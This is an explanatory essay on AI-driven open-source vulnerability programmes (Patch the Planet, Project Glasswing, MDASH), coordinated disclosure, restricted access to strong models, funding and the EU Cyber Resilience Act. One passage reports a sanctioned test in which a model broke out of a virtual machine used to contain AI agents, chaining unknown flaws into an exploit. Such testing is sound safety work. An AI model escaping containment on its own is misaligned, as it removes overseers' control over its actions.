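The link between report queues and break-ins is plausible but unproven. Projects could make it much easier to test by publishing the dates when each serious flaw was reported, when somebody first read the report and when the fix came out. Researchers could then compare those dates with the date of the first known attack on each flaw.

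## Patch the Planet and other efforts to deliver fixes first

A maintainer with hundreds of unread reports gains little from another tool that finds flaws. In 2026 several companies began sending open-source projects more useful reports, which a person had already checked and which often included a fix. OpenAI runs Patch the Planet, Anthropic runs Project Glasswing, and GitHub and Microsoft have tried a smaller pilot called MDASH. Together they have led to several hundred fixes, which protect users only once installed.

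### A week of an engineer's time

OpenAI launched Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits. The first projects included curl, Python and the Go programming language. Each job starts by asking the maintainers what they need, since a project that already has plenty of bug reports may want patches instead. A Trail of Bits engineer then spends a week working on the code with OpenAI's models.

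In one of their methods, a model analyzes past CVEs, identifies the error behind each and searches for the same error elsewhere. Other AI agents discard likely false alarms and duplicates, and an engineer tries to confirm the remaining findings. The engineer also checks them against the project's documentation, which should rule out the kind of "vulnerability" that curl's manual already described.

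OpenAI says Trail of Bits reviewed every security finding by hand before a maintainer saw it, because even the best models produce many false alarms. The engineers also write and test patches. Maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issues across 19 projects in the first week. By early November the programme covered 72 codebases. The firm had reported 2,055 issues and written fixes for 679, and projects had merged 472 of the fixes.

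Trail of Bits labels the other 1,376 issues "awaiting patch", which probably overstates the backlog. That figure is the total minus the 679, and according to an earlier version of its list, the total includes reports closed during triage. The total is also a poor measure of danger. Scapy, a tool for building and inspecting network traffic, has well over a hundred entries on the list, and many describe similar ways the program can stop working.

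Maintainers quoted on the programme's website are delighted with its reports. One rated them above "every single other report we've received this year". Another praised the findings but added that "it will take us a while to get through them all", so even welcome reports may still have to wait. Trail of Bits chose the quotes, so they are weak evidence of how the average project felt.

### Who hears about a critical flaw, and when

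Most flaws don't need an international response. For critical ones in very widely used software, OpenAI proposed a five-stage plan in October, based on its experience with PHP. According to Zorz, the stages are:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also have AI models attack the fix and look for similar flaws.
2. Some affected organisations start to prepare. A Linux distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, and a security company might write firewall rules.
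3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps people install the fix.

Whether an organisation gets early access depends on how many others it protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision. Each participant gets only what its job requires, which might be a list of warning signs or a working exploit.

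These criteria make sense, but they favour large companies. A hosting provider with 300,000 customers would have a strong case for early access. A provider with 300 would probably learn of the flaw on release day, at the same time as the attackers, and its customers would not know that their choice of provider had made this difference.

Telling governments before the fix is out also carries a risk that telling a hosting company doesn't, because some governments run hacking operations, and an unfixed flaw in common software would be very valuable to them. But public agencies can warn hospitals and power companies. OpenAI and its partners told international partners and several US bodies, including the White House's Super Intelligence Force, about the PHP flaws.

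The group would reconsider its timetable if someone exploited the flaw, details leaked, a public code change revealed it, or work on the fix stalled. This policy would have helped in October only if everyone had waited for the group's decision. Any participant who believes the flaw is no longer secret can still act alone, as Chainguard did.

OpenAI has asked for advice on several unsolved problems, including how long to keep flaws secret and how to repair software versions that no longer get updates. It has also asked whether governments or operators who lose administrative access to their own systems should ever use a vulnerability to get back in and patch them. In the long term, it envisions a service that constantly scans the whole internet and either alerts the owners of vulnerable sites or repairs the systems itself.

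Automatic repair could fix forgotten servers whose owners will never see an advisory. But entering someone else's server to fix it requires the same access as a break-in, and a faulty repair could take down thousands of sites at once, as a change at Cloudflare did in 2025. Alerts are much easier to justify, although they don't help if the server's owner has stopped reading email.

### Project Glasswing

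Anthropic started earlier and on a larger scale. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so they could look for flaws in their own software. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

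Anthropic also used Mythos to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. It flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, had examined 1,752 of those rated high or critical. They found that 91% of the 1,752 were real and that 62% deserved that rating.

One of the real flaws was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to make secure connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. Most owners of those devices don't know that wolfSSL exists, so they are the kind of people such programmes are meant to help. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

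The repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws by 22 May, and 75 of them had been patched. Across all levels of severity, the Cloud Security Alliance reports that 1,596 flaws were disclosed to 281 projects and 97 were patched. If both sets of figures use the same definitions, maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws and 2% of the others, which is consistent with busy people dealing with the worst problems first.

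In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and simply asked people to trust it. Anthropic had sent many of the reports only weeks before, but that can't fully explain the low number, because some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they had time to write fixes. Publishing the details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers.

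Anthropic also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Like the average time to exploit, this figure is probably too low, because it can include only flaws that maintainers have already patched.

Glasswing relied less on human checking than Patch the Planet did. Anthropic sent 1,129 reports of the model's findings directly to maintainers who had asked for them unchecked. If the total of 1,596 reports includes these, people had checked fewer than a third before maintainers received them. A project with its own security staff may prefer to get every report immediately, but one run by two volunteers would be better off waiting for someone else to check them first.

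Companies patched their own code faster. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model available to ordinary business customers, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. According to Anthropic, this was faster because a company can repair its own software directly, while an open-source fix usually has to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

### MDASH: from thousands of findings to 99 reports

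MDASH, short for "multi-model agentic scanning harness", is software that directs several AI models as they search code for flaws. It grew out of a US government competition to build AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. Microsoft says members of Team Atlanta, one of the finalists, joined the company to turn their research into a product.

Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers.

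The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By 15 November their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a finished release. Maintainers may not yet have got to the other 44 reports, or may have rejected some of them.

The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. If that means two days of one person's time, the six projects took 12 working days, or about an hour for each report they sent. If all seven researchers worked both days, they spent nearly seven hours per report. Both estimates include time spent on findings they rejected and did not send to maintainers.

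An ImageMagick maintainer said that it used to take 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. If the scan produced 3,000 findings and the maintainers had received them all, they would have needed 1,500 hours to read them at half an hour each, compared with about 50 hours for the 99. The filtering therefore saved the maintainers far more time than the researchers spent on it.

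It didn't remove the need for maintainers. A Netty maintainer said finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and fixing them depended entirely on how much time maintainers had. All six projects had already received support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, so they were probably better prepared than most, while an abandoned library might have nobody to open the report.

### From a flaw found to a fix installed

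The three programmes publish figures for different steps:

| Programme | Reported | Fix written | Fixed in the project's code | In a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, serious open-source flaws, 22 May | 530 | – | 75 | – |
| Patch the Planet, early November | 2,055 | 679 | 472 | – |
| MDASH, 15 November | 99 | – | 55 | 14 |

MDASH has the highest share of reports fixed, at 56%, compared with 23% for Patch the Planet and 14% for Glasswing. This doesn't prove that its method is better, because Glasswing's figures are from its second month, Patch the Planet's include reports that turned out to be wrong, and MDASH covered only six projects. Anthropic's "patched" figure may also include some fixes that had already reached a release.

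For people who use the software, only the steps after the last column matter. The share of the danger that a programme has removed is roughly

share of flaws with a released fix × share of systems that have installed it

The first share was 14% for MDASH. With the 30-day patching half-life used earlier, half of all systems would have the fixes a month after release, which brings the figure down to 7%. It should rise as more fixes come out, but it is far below the 56% that a headline might report.

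The gap between the last two columns can also be dangerous. Forty-one of the MDASH fixes had not yet reached a release, and any that were already in public code posed the same problem as fixes that developers forget to backport. Maintainers had not yet accepted 207 of Trail of Bits' fixes, and proposed changes to open-source projects are usually public. Companies that supply fixes should therefore help with releases too, especially for serious flaws.

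### Should only selected defenders get the strongest models?

Anthropic argued in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing a model like Mythos. If Anthropic had released Mythos, almost anyone could have exploited flawed software cheaply. Restricting access gave important defenders time to fix flaws before other companies built similar models.

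Trail of Bits asked a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that people use to contain AI agents. It broke out three times. The third time, it found three unknown flaws by itself and combined them into a working exploit.

The value of a head start depends on how defenders use it. Suppose criminals get an equally good model after 180 days, and the number of vulnerable systems halves every 30 days once a fix is out. If a project fixes a flaw on day 14, users have 166 days to install the fix, and only about 2% of systems are still vulnerable when criminals get the model. If the report waits in a queue and the fix comes out on day 150, half are still vulnerable. So a company that restricts its model but overwhelms maintainers with reports may waste most of the head start.

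The head start also shrinks if outsiders can find the same flaws with weaker tools. The duplicate reports sent to the Linux kernel suggest that they can. These reports were already arriving daily at about the time Glasswing began, according to a message that Willison (2026) published.

Two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla fixed a flaw in Firefox that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six contestants registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. OpenAI says they withdrew because of the fix, which suggests that several of them had found the same flaw or depended on it. Criminals may have found it too, which is a reason to fix flaws quickly rather than rely on keeping them secret.

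OpenAI also chooses who gets its most capable tools, although it presents itself as the more open company. The two companies disagree mainly about how large that group should be. In announcing Daybreak, the wider security programme that includes Patch the Planet, OpenAI wrote that frontier defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", but its cybersecurity plan also rejects unrestricted release. The Decoder's *OpenAI offers open-source maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro* reports that OpenAI grants maintainers access to Codex Security, its code-checking tool, only case by case. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* describes both companies as giving a select group of researchers access to their most advanced models.

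A more serious objection is that restricted access puts private companies in charge of dangerous knowledge. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed high or critical vulnerabilities that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. It had good reason to wait because maintainers were overloaded, but it also decided which projects would hear first. Anyone who stole the list would have had hundreds of ways to attack software that no one was repairing. Outsiders can't judge how well the company protects the list or whether it sets the right priorities.

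Access is also unequal. A large bank can become a partner, while a volunteer whose library the bank uses may have to wait for a report. Even the bank may not benefit much. Quincy Castro, the head of security at Chainguard, said banks had contacted the company because they had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities and weren't equipped to fix them.

A short period of restricted access still seems better than an immediate public release, because criminals need much less preparation than defenders. It should come with conditions, though. Maintainers of widely used projects should be among the first to get access, and someone outside the company should be able to check the list of unreported flaws and how long each has been on it. A head start of several months is hard to justify if the company doesn't pay for repairs.

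### Who pays for the repairs

AI companies mostly contribute their own products. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it promised about $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can help maintainers find flaws and draft fixes, but they don't provide an income. OpenAI gives participating projects ChatGPT Pro subscriptions and credits, though the time of Trail of Bits' engineers is probably worth more to the projects than either.

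Direct payments are small. Cochran (2026) reports that the fourth round of GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund invested more than $500,000 in 50 projects, an average of roughly $10,000 each, and paired maintainers with security experts. At $60 an hour, $10,000 pays for about 167 hours, enough to handle around 40 reports at four hours each. That would greatly help a project that gets few reports, but OpenSSL, the encryption library, would soon use up the money because it gets about 70 security messages a month, up from nine.

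Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, lists five industry efforts announced between May and July:

| Effort | Founder |
|---|---|
| Project Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat |
| Athena | Chainguard |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation |
| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | FINOS, a forum for the financial sector |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA |

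Lightwell has by far the largest sum attached to it, $5 billion, or about 10,000 times the GitHub round. But its stated mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's business customers. Everyone else, including the primary school with its website, can benefit only if Red Hat's engineers send their fixes back to the original projects as well as repairing the versions that Red Hat sells.

Because there are so many efforts, they could also repeat each other's work and add to the duplicate reports that maintainers already receive. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to build a central clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse could help a lot by merging duplicates before they reach maintainers. But it would also hold a very large collection of unfixed flaws, with the same risks as Anthropic's list.

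### What European law asks of manufacturers

The European Union has chosen instead to make companies responsible for the products they sell. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network.

The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Once a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer also has to tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents. The duties also cover products that were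 already on the market.

So a firewall maker that sells in the EU and learned in October that attackers were using the PHP flaws against its devices had one day to warn the authorities, even if it had no fix of its own yet. The early warning lets officials alert other organisations, but it also means more people know about an unfixed flaw.

The duty starts only when a manufacturer knows of an attack. A company that uses an AI model to find 500 flaws doesn't have to report them under this rule if it doesn't know of any attackers using them.

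Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to check the outside components they use and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Someone who buys a camera or a router will therefore be more likely to get a fix for a library inside it. For the most serious violations, authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

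The Act's rules are lighter for open-source organisations. It defines an "open-source software steward" as an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. The Apache Software Foundation is the kind of body lawmakers had in mind. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report exploited vulnerabilities. Stewards can't be fined for breaking these rules.

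Volunteers who contribute to a project they aren't responsible for have no duties under the Act, and neither does someone who publishes free software without making a business of it. A programmer who sells the software, or charges more for support than it costs to provide, may count as a manufacturer.

From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainer. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the relevant code. This could turn many companies that now only use open-source software into contributors, but it could also produce another wave of reports. If 200 manufacturers use the same library and a tenth of them find the same flaw, its maintainer will get 20 reports and perhaps several incompatible fixes.

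The Act doesn't require any of those manufacturers to pay the maintainer for reading them. It also doesn't require the maintainer to accept a fix, so a manufacturer can meet its legal duty while the original library, and every other program that uses it, stays vulnerable.
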